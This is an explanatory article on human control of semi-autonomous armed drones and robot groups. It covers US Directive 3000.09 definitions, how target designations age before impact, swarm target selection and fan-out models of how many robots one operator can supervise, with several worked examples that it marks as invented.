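# Human control of semi-autonomous armed robots, singly and in coordinated groups

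## What "human in the loop" and "semi-autonomous" mean for armed robots

A semi-autonomous weapon is an armed machine that attacks only the targets a person has picked and does some or all of the remaining work by itself. The term covers some guided missiles as well as armed drones, ground vehicles and boats.

In a simple case, a soldier watching video from a small drone sees an enemy vehicle and marks it on the screen, which is called designation. The drone turns towards the vehicle. A few seconds later the radio link drops, so the soldier's picture freezes and the drone can no longer receive commands. It keeps the vehicle in view of its own camera, steers to it and explodes. The soldier chose the target, but the drone did everything after that, and nobody could have called off the attack once the link dropped.

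Weapons of this kind already exist. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, gives the example of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that can wait in the air before it strikes). Early versions could steer themselves to a designated target over the last stretch of flight (terminal guidance) and keep pursuing it after the data link failed. Even so, operators mostly flew them by hand and handed over control only for the final dive.

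### Who does what in an attack

Military writers break an attack into a sequence of steps, often called the kill chain. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as the target, approve the attack, pursue the target, strike it and assess the result. Lists vary in length and wording, but these seven steps are enough to show where types of weapon differ.

| Step | Remotely piloted | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Fully autonomous |
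|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, through the machine's sensors | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Person | Person | Machine goes ahead unless a person stops it | Nobody, after activation |
| Pursue | Person | Machine, for at least part of the way | Machine, while a person can stop it | Machine |
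| Strike | Person | Machine, on the person's earlier choice | Machine, while a person can stop it | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person or machine | Person or machine | Person or machine |

Selecting and approving a target are often a single act, as with the soldier at the screen. They can also be split between two people, such as a pilot who marks the vehicle and a commander who decides whether to approve it.

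Semi-autonomous weapons can do more without a person than the name suggests. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the functions that such a weapon may automate: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to the operator, ranking the targets that the operator has selected, timing the shot, and providing terminal guidance. A machine could therefore find a vehicle, label it a tank and show it to the operator, who might only have to select it with one touch on a screen. The machine could then choose when to fire and guide the munition to the target. The category guarantees that a person made a choice, but not that they knew much about the target or had long to think.

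### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

That list comes from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and reissued it under the same title in 2023. Its vocabulary has since spread into public debate well beyond the Pentagon.

Under the 2023 wording, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons also fall under this definition, because a person can override them but they need no more input to pick a target and attack it. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

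Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects its targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, bases the categories on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and destroys them. Just Security judges it arguably autonomous under the US definition, because its users send it after radars in general and no person picks the particular radar. By contrast, a drone of the 2020s with far better software that can recognise and rank vehicles is semi-autonomous as long as a person picks the vehicle.

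The 2023 text tightens this by defining a specific target group, which the 2012 text did not. The term means a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla. It does not cover a general class of targets or a type, such as a given model of tank. An operator who sends a machine to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the machine that selects the tanks is an autonomous weapon.

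In 2023 the Department of Defense also dropped the word "human" before "operator". The operator must still be a person, because the glossary defines the term that way, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out in its review of the new text. A change to the definition of "target selection" drew less notice. In 2012 the department defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Because a determination is a decision and identification is a routine task for software, the new word makes it a little less clear where recognising a target stops and selecting it starts. It would be wrong to infer a plan from this change. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the revision offered "clarifications and refinements", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates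 guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected, so one machine can meet both definitions. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them as operator-supervised. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether each attack goes ahead. If that account is right, these drones are semi-autonomous because of a setting and a procedure, and a change of orders could make them autonomous. The directive allows for weapons with both modes and treats them as autonomous for senior review.

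It is also hard for outsiders to establish what operators intended. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation relayed in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone towards the station and software then picked the specific object, probably some propane tanks. If the operators meant to destroy the station, the software only chose the point of impact on a target that people had selected, but if they meant the drone to look for something worth hitting there, the software selected the target. Investigators who examined the wreckage could work out what the software was capable of, but wreckage is poor evidence of what the operators intended.

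### Missiles that lock on after launch

Homing missiles that lock on after launch seem to break the rule. When a missile locks on before launch, the operator can see which object its seeker (the missile's own sensor) has locked on to, and then fires. But a missile that locks on after launch switches on its seeker only in flight, perhaps when the target is far out of the operator's sight. It then homes in on an object it finds by itself, without anyone confirming that it is the right one.

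The Department of Defense nonetheless counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the people who launch them follow certain tactics and procedures. Once the seeker switches on, it can detect objects only within a limited space, which the directive calls the acquisition basket. The tactics and procedures must maximise the probability that this basket contains only targets an operator has selected. If the only ship in the basket is the one the operator chose, there is no other ship for the missile to select, and it carries out the operator's earlier choice.

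So the classification depends on how people use the missile, and on a probability. If they fire the same missile towards a stretch of sea where an enemy ship might be, with other vessels nearby, the missile's sensor determines which one it hits. The condition requires the highest probability that procedures can achieve, but sets no minimum. The missile could therefore hit a fishing boat that strays into the basket, and the attack would still be semi-autonomous by definition.

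The soldier's drone in the opening case is easier to classify as semi-autonomous, because it had the designated vehicle in view before the link failed. The 2012 directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting and engaging new targets by itself when it lost its link.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses different terms, in which the "loop" is the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. The Congressional Research Service matches the two sets of terms. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, so they attack nothing until a person acts. Operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, so an attack proceeds unless a person stops it. Fully autonomous weapons have the human out of the loop.

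The match is useful but loose, and Outlook India rightly cautions that these labels are not universally agreed legal classifications. Directive 3000.09 never uses the phrase "in the loop", but a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that the directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it contains a procedure for approving weapons that select targets on their own.

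According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 uses another definition. It defines human-in-the-loop systems as those "in which a human initiates actions", and describes an expected move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Initiating an action is a weaker condition than selecting a target, because a soldier who launches a Harpy initiates an action without choosing which radar it attacks. "In the loop" is a definite description of a weapon only if it means that a person acts on each specific target or target group before the attack on it.

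A person can also be "in the loop" for only part of an attack, although the phrase suggests someone who stays involved to the end. In the opening case, the soldier was in the loop when he marked the vehicle but had no part in it when the drone struck. An operator watching a supervised weapon over a working link never picks the target, but may be able to stop the attack after the point where the soldier with the semi-autonomous drone no longer can. One of the main disputes over meaningful human control is whether choosing the target matters more than being able to stop the attack later. Meaningful human control is the contested standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it.

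### Why armies hand more of the attack to machines

Two practical pressures push the work from the left of the table towards the right, and they act on different steps.

The radio link is the first weakness. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes it as a tether. Most uncrewed systems need a continuous connection to a person, which jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut. A remotely piloted drone that loses its link usually fails its mission. If the drone can finish the pursuit alone, it needs the link only until the operator has designated the target.

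Autonomous navigation appears to make drone strikes much more likely to succeed. An earlier study from the same institute, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. If each attempt is independent, one success takes an average of five to ten drones under manual control and fewer than two with autonomous navigation. This agrees with the study's own count, which fell from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

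These figures need some caution because the study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. Its headline claim of a three- to fourfold improvement also fits only the low end of the improvements its own ranges imply. According to the study, Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to arrive within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point on the target. A higher success rate by that measure is good evidence that the drone gets near the target, but weaker evidence of how often it hits precisely what the operator marked.

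The other pressure is a shortage of people. Ukraine faces a much larger Russian force, and its soldiers tire. CSIS counts three to six people for one small drone to hit one target, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, so at that ratio it runs out of crews before it runs out of drones.

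Terminal guidance only partly helps with this. It lowers the skill required, and CSIS reports in its study of Ukraine that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. More soldiers can then do the job, but each drone still needs someone to fly it to the area and designate a target. Reducing the number of people per robot requires one person to command several robots at once.

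### Many robots and coordinated groups

Robots deployed together do not necessarily coordinate with each other. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation of its kind, but says people were still steering the machines by remote control. The robots followed a common plan only because their operators did, and a person would have had to notice if two drones went for the same trench.

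In a coordinated group, several robots follow one plan under shared human control. The operator gives the group an order. Software then assigns tasks, keeps the robots out of each other's way and tracks their positions, doing at least part of the work that the separate pilots at Lyptsi had to do themselves. A swarm is a coordinated group whose members divide the work among themselves. If one fails, the others take over its task without waiting for a person to reassign it.

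Many drone operators in Ukraine use software every day that gives them a shared map and keeps their drones apart. Swarming was much further from routine use when CSIS studied the Ukrainian forces. CSIS found small experiments, but no swarm whose drones communicate, make decisions and adapt together. The latest events in that study date from December 2024, so it is a baseline for later claims but is out of date as a description of the state of the art.

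The important difference for human control is what the operator selects. If ten pilots fly ten drones, each pilot looks at one object and designates it. A single operator commanding ten drones could also designate ten vehicles one by one and let the software assign a drone to each, so a person would still have chosen every vehicle. Or the operator could designate a whole formation and let the group of drones pick vehicles within it. Directive 3000.09 counts that as semi-autonomous too, because a particular formation is a specific target group, but no person has looked at each vehicle and chosen it.

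Just Security describes a case where this goes wrong. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists, and the drones would have to identify which tanks had been part of it. The directive does not settle how tightly bounded a target group must be, or what happens to the operator's selection when the group dissolves. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

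CSIS argues that the software directing a group can itself select and engage targets in the directive's sense, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly cover it. Suppose planning software picks the targets and sends them to drones that only home in on the targets they are given. Each drone on its own behaves exactly like the one in the opening case. But the directive requires an operator to have selected the targets, and an operator is a person. On that reading, the drones and the software together form an autonomous weapon, even though no single drone selected a target.

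## What the machine decides after a person picks the target

After the soldier with the small drone chooses a truck, the drone still has to track it among everything else in view, steer to it and hit it. Suppose the soldier marks the truck from about a kilometre away, the link fails after 20 seconds and the drone hits the truck after 60. The times are invented, but the distance is close to practice. CSIS found that Ukrainian software recognised targets in combat from an average of 1 km away, and from up to 2 km in the best conditions.

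### From designation to impact

When the soldier touches the screen, he knows what the video shows and what his unit has told him. That may be a lot (the truck left an ammunition depot an hour ago) or very little. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". Such an interface helps him understand what the weapon is doing, but it can't show who is in the truck.

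Very little of the soldier's knowledge passes to the drone. The software receives a patch of the image and searches each new picture for the best match. It doesn't receive his reason for choosing this truck, so it can't detect if that reason stops being true. At this point he can still call off the attack.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) splits that duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that what is about to be hit is what the information describes. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person can finish the first three before the pursuit starts. The fourth isn't finished until impact, and the machine does a growing share of it.

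For the next 20 seconds, the soldier and the software both receive the drone's images. The soldier sees a marker on the screen and can check that it is on the right truck. The software decides by itself which object in each new image is the marked one. It also applies a threshold, which somebody set before the mission, for how good the match must be for the drone to continue. If the match falls below the threshold, the drone might fly to where the truck is expected to be, look for it again or give up, and the soldier may not know which. He can stop the attack if the weapon accepts an abort command and he notices in time that something is wrong.

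Once the link fails, the soldier has only the last frame he received. The machine handles the rest of the pursuit and the exact point of impact. No person can call it off, so it will abort only if someone built in a rule for that beforehand. Sari reports that, according to its manufacturer, the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, aborts automatically if the radar stops transmitting before impact. Such a rule covers only the case its designers thought of. A bus stopped beside the radar gives off no radar signal, so it would not trigger the abort.

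Even with a perfect link, the soldier could not respond to something that happened just before the end, because the video arrives late, he needs time to notice and decide, and the abort command has to travel back. Suppose these delays total 5 seconds (another invented number). Since the link fails at 20 seconds, he can respond only to what happens in the first 15, and nobody can respond to what happens in the remaining 45.

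How much it matters that a person can stop a weapon after activating it is disputed. A monograph on autonomous weapons from the US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. Others insist that control is "meaningful" only if a person can deactivate the weapon at any step. Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy defence secretary, reports this view in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* but does not find it in American policy. For a semi-autonomous weapon, the answer depends on whether the judgment made at designation is still right at impact. If it is, the soldier would have had no reason to abort. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2020), is concerned that autonomy puts more distance in time,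 space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences, any of which could make the judgment wrong.

### How the wrong thing gets hit

Some attacks are wrong before the machine does anything, because a person has misidentified the target. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan were due to misidentification. In one case, forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men. Human operators reportedly made most of these misidentifications.

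Terminal guidance does not correct the choice of a misidentified target, and it makes a hit on that target more likely. CSIS's interviews suggest that autonomous navigation makes strikes several times more likely to succeed, and there is no obvious reason the gain would be smaller for a wrongly designated tractor than for a tank. Work expects software that recognises targets to reduce misidentification, and it may well do so in settings such as air combat. But the operator's first belief about the object then comes partly from the software, so the two are no longer independent checks on each other.

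Tracking can fail differently, by switching to the wrong target. When two similar trucks pass each other, their images overlap for a moment, and the marker can end up on the wrong one. The software compares appearance and predicted position, and during the overlap both trucks may match equally well, so there may be no warning. A soldier watching live video might notice the switch. Without live video, the drone attacks the wrong truck and its software registers nothing unusual. CSIS reports that Ukrainian systems have had difficulty tracking some targets, including fast-moving and camouflaged ones.

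When the truck drives behind a row of trees, the software can no longer follow it and must instead pick, from whatever comes out, the object that most resembles it. If three trucks of the same model come out and the software cannot tell them apart, it has a two in three chance of choosing the wrong one. Sari notes that Norway's military manual requires forces attacking a person to identify him again if they lose sight of him. A soldier who does this can draw on everything that made him choose the person in the first place, while software that goes by resemblance alone cannot. For an instant, that software is choosing a target, even though the weapon is semi-autonomous and a person made the original designation.

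The tracker can also be following the right object after the attack has become wrong, for example because a family has walked up to the truck, or because the soldier the operator designated has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. In a working paper, ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people put wounded, sick and surrendering combatants at risk. The warning concerns weapons that select their own targets, but the designated soldier is no better off once the link to the operator is lost. A better tracker does not help him, because it keeps following a person who crouches, turns or lifts his arms and does not distinguish surrender from any other change of posture.

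Losing the link removes the operator's chance to correct these errors, though it does not cause them. When the picture freezes and he sends the abort, he may have no way to tell whether the drone received it.

### How a designation ages

The longer the gap between designation and impact, the more time the scene has to change. A change is relevant if it would have led the operator to choose differently, such as a civilian arriving or the crew surrendering. To see how fast the risk of a relevant change grows, suppose one happens every 10 minutes on average. This rate and all the rates below are invented.

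If a period of *t* minutes is divided into a large number *n* of equal slices, each slice has a *t*/(10*n*) chance of containing a relevant change. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *t*/(10*n*))^*n*, which approaches e^(−*t*/10) as *n* grows. The chance of at least one relevant change is therefore 1 − e^(−*t*/10), or about 10% after 1 minute, 50% after 7 and 86% after 20.

| Average time between relevant changes | Strike lasting 30 seconds | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
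|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (busy street) | 39% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| 2 hours (empty ground) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 15% |

A strike that takes seconds is therefore very different from a search that takes 20 minutes, even if the same person designates the same vehicle with the same care. But speed alone does not make an attack safe. A one-minute strike on the busy street in the invented example carries more risk than a 20-minute flight over empty ground.

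The formula assumes that the original designation was right, that changes come at a steady average rate, and that one change doesn't affect the likelihood of another. The last two assumptions are doubtful in war, because people leave a school or a mosque together, and a first explosion brings rescuers and sends soldiers running. The formula also counts changes that undo themselves, such as a cyclist who has come and gone before impact, so it can overstate the danger at the moment of impact. It is best used to compare short attacks with long ones, and the 86% figure is not the chance that a real strike goes wrong.

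The risk depends on how long before impact someone could last both see the scene and stop the attack. In the 60-second strike that time is 45 seconds, which gives a 7% chance of a change nobody can act on. In a 20-minute flight, if the link holds throughout and the operator spots every change, he is unable to act only in the last 5 seconds, and the risk is about 0.8%. If he spots only nine in ten changes, it rises to about 19%. If the link fails soon after launch, it reaches about 86%. A person watching a long flight can therefore reduce the risk a lot, but even a small share of missed changes adds up over 20 minutes.

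Military lawyers already treat target designations as temporary. British forces must keep reviewing their target lists as circumstances change, and under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, forces must still verify a target that is on an approved list, as Sari shows. Lawyers have not settled how long a check remains valid after the weapon is launched. Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac, whom Sari cites, treated this as an open question for autonomous weapons in 2021. The answer matters a great deal for a drone that flies for 20 minutes, but hardly at all for a missile that arrives in seconds.

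The designation of a moving target also becomes less useful over time because the weapon has more ground to search. Work explains that if an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s found no ship where it expected one, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached at maximum speed since launch. For a target moving at speed *v* for time *t*, that area is a circle of π(*vt*)², so it grows with the square of the time. A vehicle driving at 30 km/h could be anywhere in 0.8 square kilometres after one minute and anywhere in 314 square kilometres after 20 minutes.

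After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to hunt mobile missile launchers over an area of about 160 square kilometres. It passed its tests, but according to Work it never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or time grew. A data link would have let an operator check its targets, but it would also have added cost and a new vulnerability.

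### Object, group, category and area

An operator can designate more than a single object, and the looser the designation, the more the machine has to choose.

| What the person designates | What the person has settled | What is left to the machine | Who selects the thing that gets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object (this truck) | Which truck | Whether the object in view is still that truck | Person |
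| A group (this tank formation) | Which formation | Which tank each weapon hits, and whether a tank belongs to the formation | Person selects the group, machine the individual tank |
| A category (enemy radars) | Which types, and where to look | Whether anything in the area fits, and which one to hit | Machine |
| An area to search (this grid square) | Where to look | Which objects there to attack, by a stored list or by learned patterns | Machine |

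An operator who sends a weapon after a category of target usually also gives it an area to search. An area is different from a point. As Sari notes, a missile that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes there selects nothing, because a person determined in advance what was there.

Designating a group as the target is older than the current debate. In 2003, American forces in Iraq used an air-dropped weapon that, according to Work, released 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, each able to pick its own armoured vehicle. The Pentagon regards such weapons as semi-autonomous, which is reasonable if the group is compact. In this weapon's best configuration, the target area measured roughly 460 by 150 metres, and the munitions chose targets within it shortly after release. The more spread out the vehicles are, the more the classification depends on calling them a group.

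When a person specifies only a category of target, the machine clearly selects the individual target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often under supervision. Radars also suit this use because, as Sari points out, the Harpy recognises a radar by its hostile signal, which is the feature that puts it in the category. A weapon that recognises vehicles by sight has to rely on learned visual features that are only correlated with being, for example, a rocket launcher.

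That difference matters most when targets are rare. In another invented example, a search area holds one rocket launcher and 50 lorries, and the software recognises 95% of launchers but also mistakes 5% of lorries for one. On average it will flag 0.95 launchers and 2.5 lorries, so only about 28% of the objects it flags are launchers. If the same software is tracking a launcher that a person has already picked out, it doesn't have to examine the 50 lorries, so it has far fewer chances to be wrong even though its error rate per object is the same.

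Operators also designate areas in the war in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Ukraine's defence ministry says they fly drones to a target grid, where software recognises and marks a target. Unless a person confirms the mark, the software has selected the target.

Target selection can pass to the machine in mid-flight. The operator of the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael, normally assigns it a particular target before release. Sari reports that, according to Rafael, the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether the munition may attack another object if it cannot find that target. Rafael described automatic selection of a second target as a possible later addition. With such a fallback switched on, the operator in effect authorises the machine to choose a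 different target if it cannot find the first.

### The tank formation that scattered

Just Security's example of a swarm sent against a tank formation that has scattered combines all of these issues. A reconnaissance aircraft spotted the tanks 20 minutes before the swarm launched, and the flight takes more time. The question is whether the commander's original choice covers each tank.

There is a decent argument that it does. The commander chose the formation, and therefore every tank in it, and the tanks that drove into a wood still belonged to the enemy's army. The directive's definition of a specific target group does not require the members to stay close together. This argument would succeed if the aircraft had followed each tank the whole time and passed the tracking data to the swarm. Sari describes tracking as what keeps a target's identification valid until the attack.

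Without those tracks, the drones can recognise a tank but cannot determine which formation it came from. They are then carrying out the instruction "attack tanks in this area", which designates a category and an area. A tank they find might belong to the original formation, another enemy unit or the commander's own side. If it belongs to another enemy unit, destroying it may well be lawful, but no person selected it. The swarm would then be acting as an autonomous weapon, regardless of how it was classified at launch.

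The delay weakens a defence of the attack based on the rule for missiles that lock on after launch, where the Pentagon accepts a probability in place of certainty. That reasoning might cover the swarm if the formation's tanks are the only tanks for miles around. But at 30 km/h they could be anywhere in those 314 square kilometres by the time the swarm sets off, and that is about twice the area that worried Pentagon leaders in the weapon they rejected. Tanks looking for cover would probably stop much sooner, and if none has gone more than 2 km, the area is about 13 square kilometres. Even then, if five other tanks were in that area with ten from the formation, one in three of the tanks the swarm found would be one nobody had chosen.

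Finding the right tank is also not enough. Suppose the tanks stood together in the open when the commander approved the attack, and he judged the danger to civilians on that basis. One of them is now parked against a farmhouse he has never seen. Sari argues that nobody can assess the expected harm to civilians without knowing the target's location and immediate surroundings. The commander's choice of target may still include this tank, but he has not judged whether attacking it beside the farmhouse is acceptable.

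So the original choice covers only the tanks that someone has tracked, or that the drones can reliably tie to the formation, and only as long as the surroundings have not changed in a way that matters. For the others, a person has to choose again. The UN negotiators' June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, does not settle what happens when a group breaks up. It excludes from its definition of autonomous weapons any system whose users determine the "specific target or group of targets", whereas the March wording mentioned only specific targets. According to Just Security, searching for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and it is unclear whether the commander could be held responsible if the swarm then violated the laws of war.

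Under the directive as Work quotes it, a weapon should complete its attack within a time frame consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and otherwise break off or ask for more human input. Breaking off wastes the mission, and asking requires a working link and an operator who is free to answer. If ten drones each find a tank at about the same time, the operator has ten tanks to check, and each answer starts to go out of date as soon as he gives it.

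## Models of how many armed robots one person can supervise

Most models of supervision are based on the operator's time, which runs short when many robots need checking at once. The best known model estimates fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once without loss of performance. Researchers at Brigham Young University developed it in the early 2000s for robots that had to find their way around obstacles, but it usually gives too high a number for armed robots.

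### Deriving fan-out

The calculation uses two durations, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then spend on the robot to bring its performance back up.

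Say a robot works acceptably for 60 seconds after the operator turns away, and then needs 20 seconds of his attention. During those 60 seconds he can deal with three other robots for 20 seconds each, and then the first one needs him again. He can therefore manage four, the three that fit into the neglect time and the one he started with. The same reasoning works for other durations:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 60/20 + 1 = 4

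A fifth robot would not fit, because each robot would then have to wait 80 seconds for its turn.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the same formula from the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes. In this example, each robot takes 20 seconds out of every 80, or a quarter of the operator's time, so four robots leave no time for anything unexpected. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Three of these robots would keep the operator busy 75% of the time, and two would take 50%, so a 70% limit reduces the maximum from four robots to two.

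The formula assumes identical robots, but Crandall and Goodrich's group also gives a test for mixed teams. A team passes if each robot can manage alone while the operator deals with all the others. If one of the four robots can manage only 30 seconds alone, the team fails the test, because the operator needs 60 seconds to deal with the other three.

The results of these models depend heavily on how acceptable performance is measured. For a robot crossing a field, the measure might be how fast it approaches its goal. Olsen and Goodrich point out that this can mislead, since a robot can approach its goal quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an armed drone can score well on tracking while following the wrong truck.

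An armed robot has two neglect times, which are how long the drone can fly and track without help and how long the operator's designation stays good enough to act on. Suppose the drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and each check takes 20 seconds. Fan-out is then 600/20 + 1 = 31. If something relevant changes around a target every 10 minutes on average, as in the earlier invented example of ageing designations, the chance of a change reaches 5% after about 30 seconds. A commander who accepts no more than that needs the operator to look again every 30 seconds, so with the same drones and operator, fan-out falls to 30/20 + 1 = 2.5, or two whole drones.

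### Time lost to waiting

The basic formula also assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs attention. Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to the formula. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, and it then waits while the operator works out what to do.

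They count the first delay as part of interaction time and add the other two together as waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time is added to the denominator because it in effect lengthens each interaction. A robot that needs 20 seconds of help but waits 20 seconds to get it performs badly for 40 seconds. In the running example, this reduces fan-out from 4 to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5.

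Queues form even if the robots work independently. Suppose each of the four robots needs the operator a quarter of the time, at random moments rather than in turn. When one needs him, the chance that none of the other three does is 0.75³, or 42%. The other 58% of the time he is already busy, and the resulting queues raise that share.

To estimate the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a strike mission, with one of four levels of software help. Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%. Problems that the operator had failed to notice, rather than queues, caused most of the waiting: 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

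At the highest level of help, the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, which puts the human on the loop. Predicted fan-out still fell by 36%. At the level below, the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in these future problems that they neglected drones that needed them at the time. With only three people at each level, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the result gives reason to doubt that automating the last step frees as much of the operator's attention as the basic formula implies.

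Neglect time also depends on the operator, who has to guess how long he can leave each robot. Olsen and Goodrich noted that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a new model that separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In the paper's validation study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out. An operator who is willing to leave each robot for only 30 seconds will manage two, even if all of them could work alone for 60. With armed robots, overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence, because a robot left too long may strike before the operator looks again.

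### Twelve requests in a minute

All these formulas use averages, but requests to approve an attack are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Robots that set off together reach the target area at about the same time, and if they come upon a convoy, they may find a dozen vehicles in the same minute.

If one operator must decide on 12 approval requests within 60 seconds, they have an average of 5 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a label and press a button, but probably not to compare the label with the picture, look for people nearby and remember why this kind of vehicle was worth attacking.

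The fan-out formula uses average times, so it does not account for requests that arrive together. Suppose each robot asks for approval once an hour and each request takes 20 seconds to check properly. Neglect time is then 3,580 seconds, and fan-out is 3,580/20 + 1 = 180 robots. But if 12 robots make their hourly requests in the same minute, the operator has one minute to do four minutes of checking.

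Crandall and colleagues state that their formula is for independent robots, meaning that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. This assumption fails for a swarm, whose robots are designed to do each other's jobs and to affect each other's performance.

At 20 seconds per request, the supervisor can check three of the 12 within the minute. If the robots need his approval to attack (a human in the loop), the other nine attacks don't happen in time. People on his own side may die as a result, and he will be under pressure to check faster. If the robots attack unless he stops them (a human on the loop), the other nine attacks go ahead unchecked.

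Software could spread the requests out, but what the operator saw may then be out of date by the time a robot strikes. If he takes the full four minutes and the robots all strike when he has finished, his first approval is 220 seconds old by then. At one relevant change every 10 minutes, the chance that something relevant has changed around that first vehicle is 31%. If the robots strike one by one instead, the remaining crews will run for cover after the first explosion, and their vehicles may no longer be where he saw them.

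### Approving a strike, a group or an area

The other way to save the operator's time is to ask him for fewer decisions. For a convoy of 12 vehicles, the options look like this:

| What the operator approves | Number of decisions | What a person still judges | What passes to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | 12 | Whether to attack this vehicle, in these surroundings, now | Which robot goes, by which route |
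| The group | 1 | Whether this convoy is a proper target and worth the expected harm | Which vehicles belong to it, and each one's surroundings when the robots arrive |
| A task or an area | 1, possibly before anyone has seen the convoy | Whether to attack things of this kind, in this place, until a set time | The choice of every target |

Approving each strike separately preserves the most human judgement, provided the operator has time to exercise it. With 5 seconds per vehicle, he may know less about any one of them than if he had spent the whole minute studying the convoy. Group approval would give him that minute, in which he could notice a bus among the lorries. But like any other target designation, his decision can become out of date, and nobody will ask him to confirm it before the robots strike.

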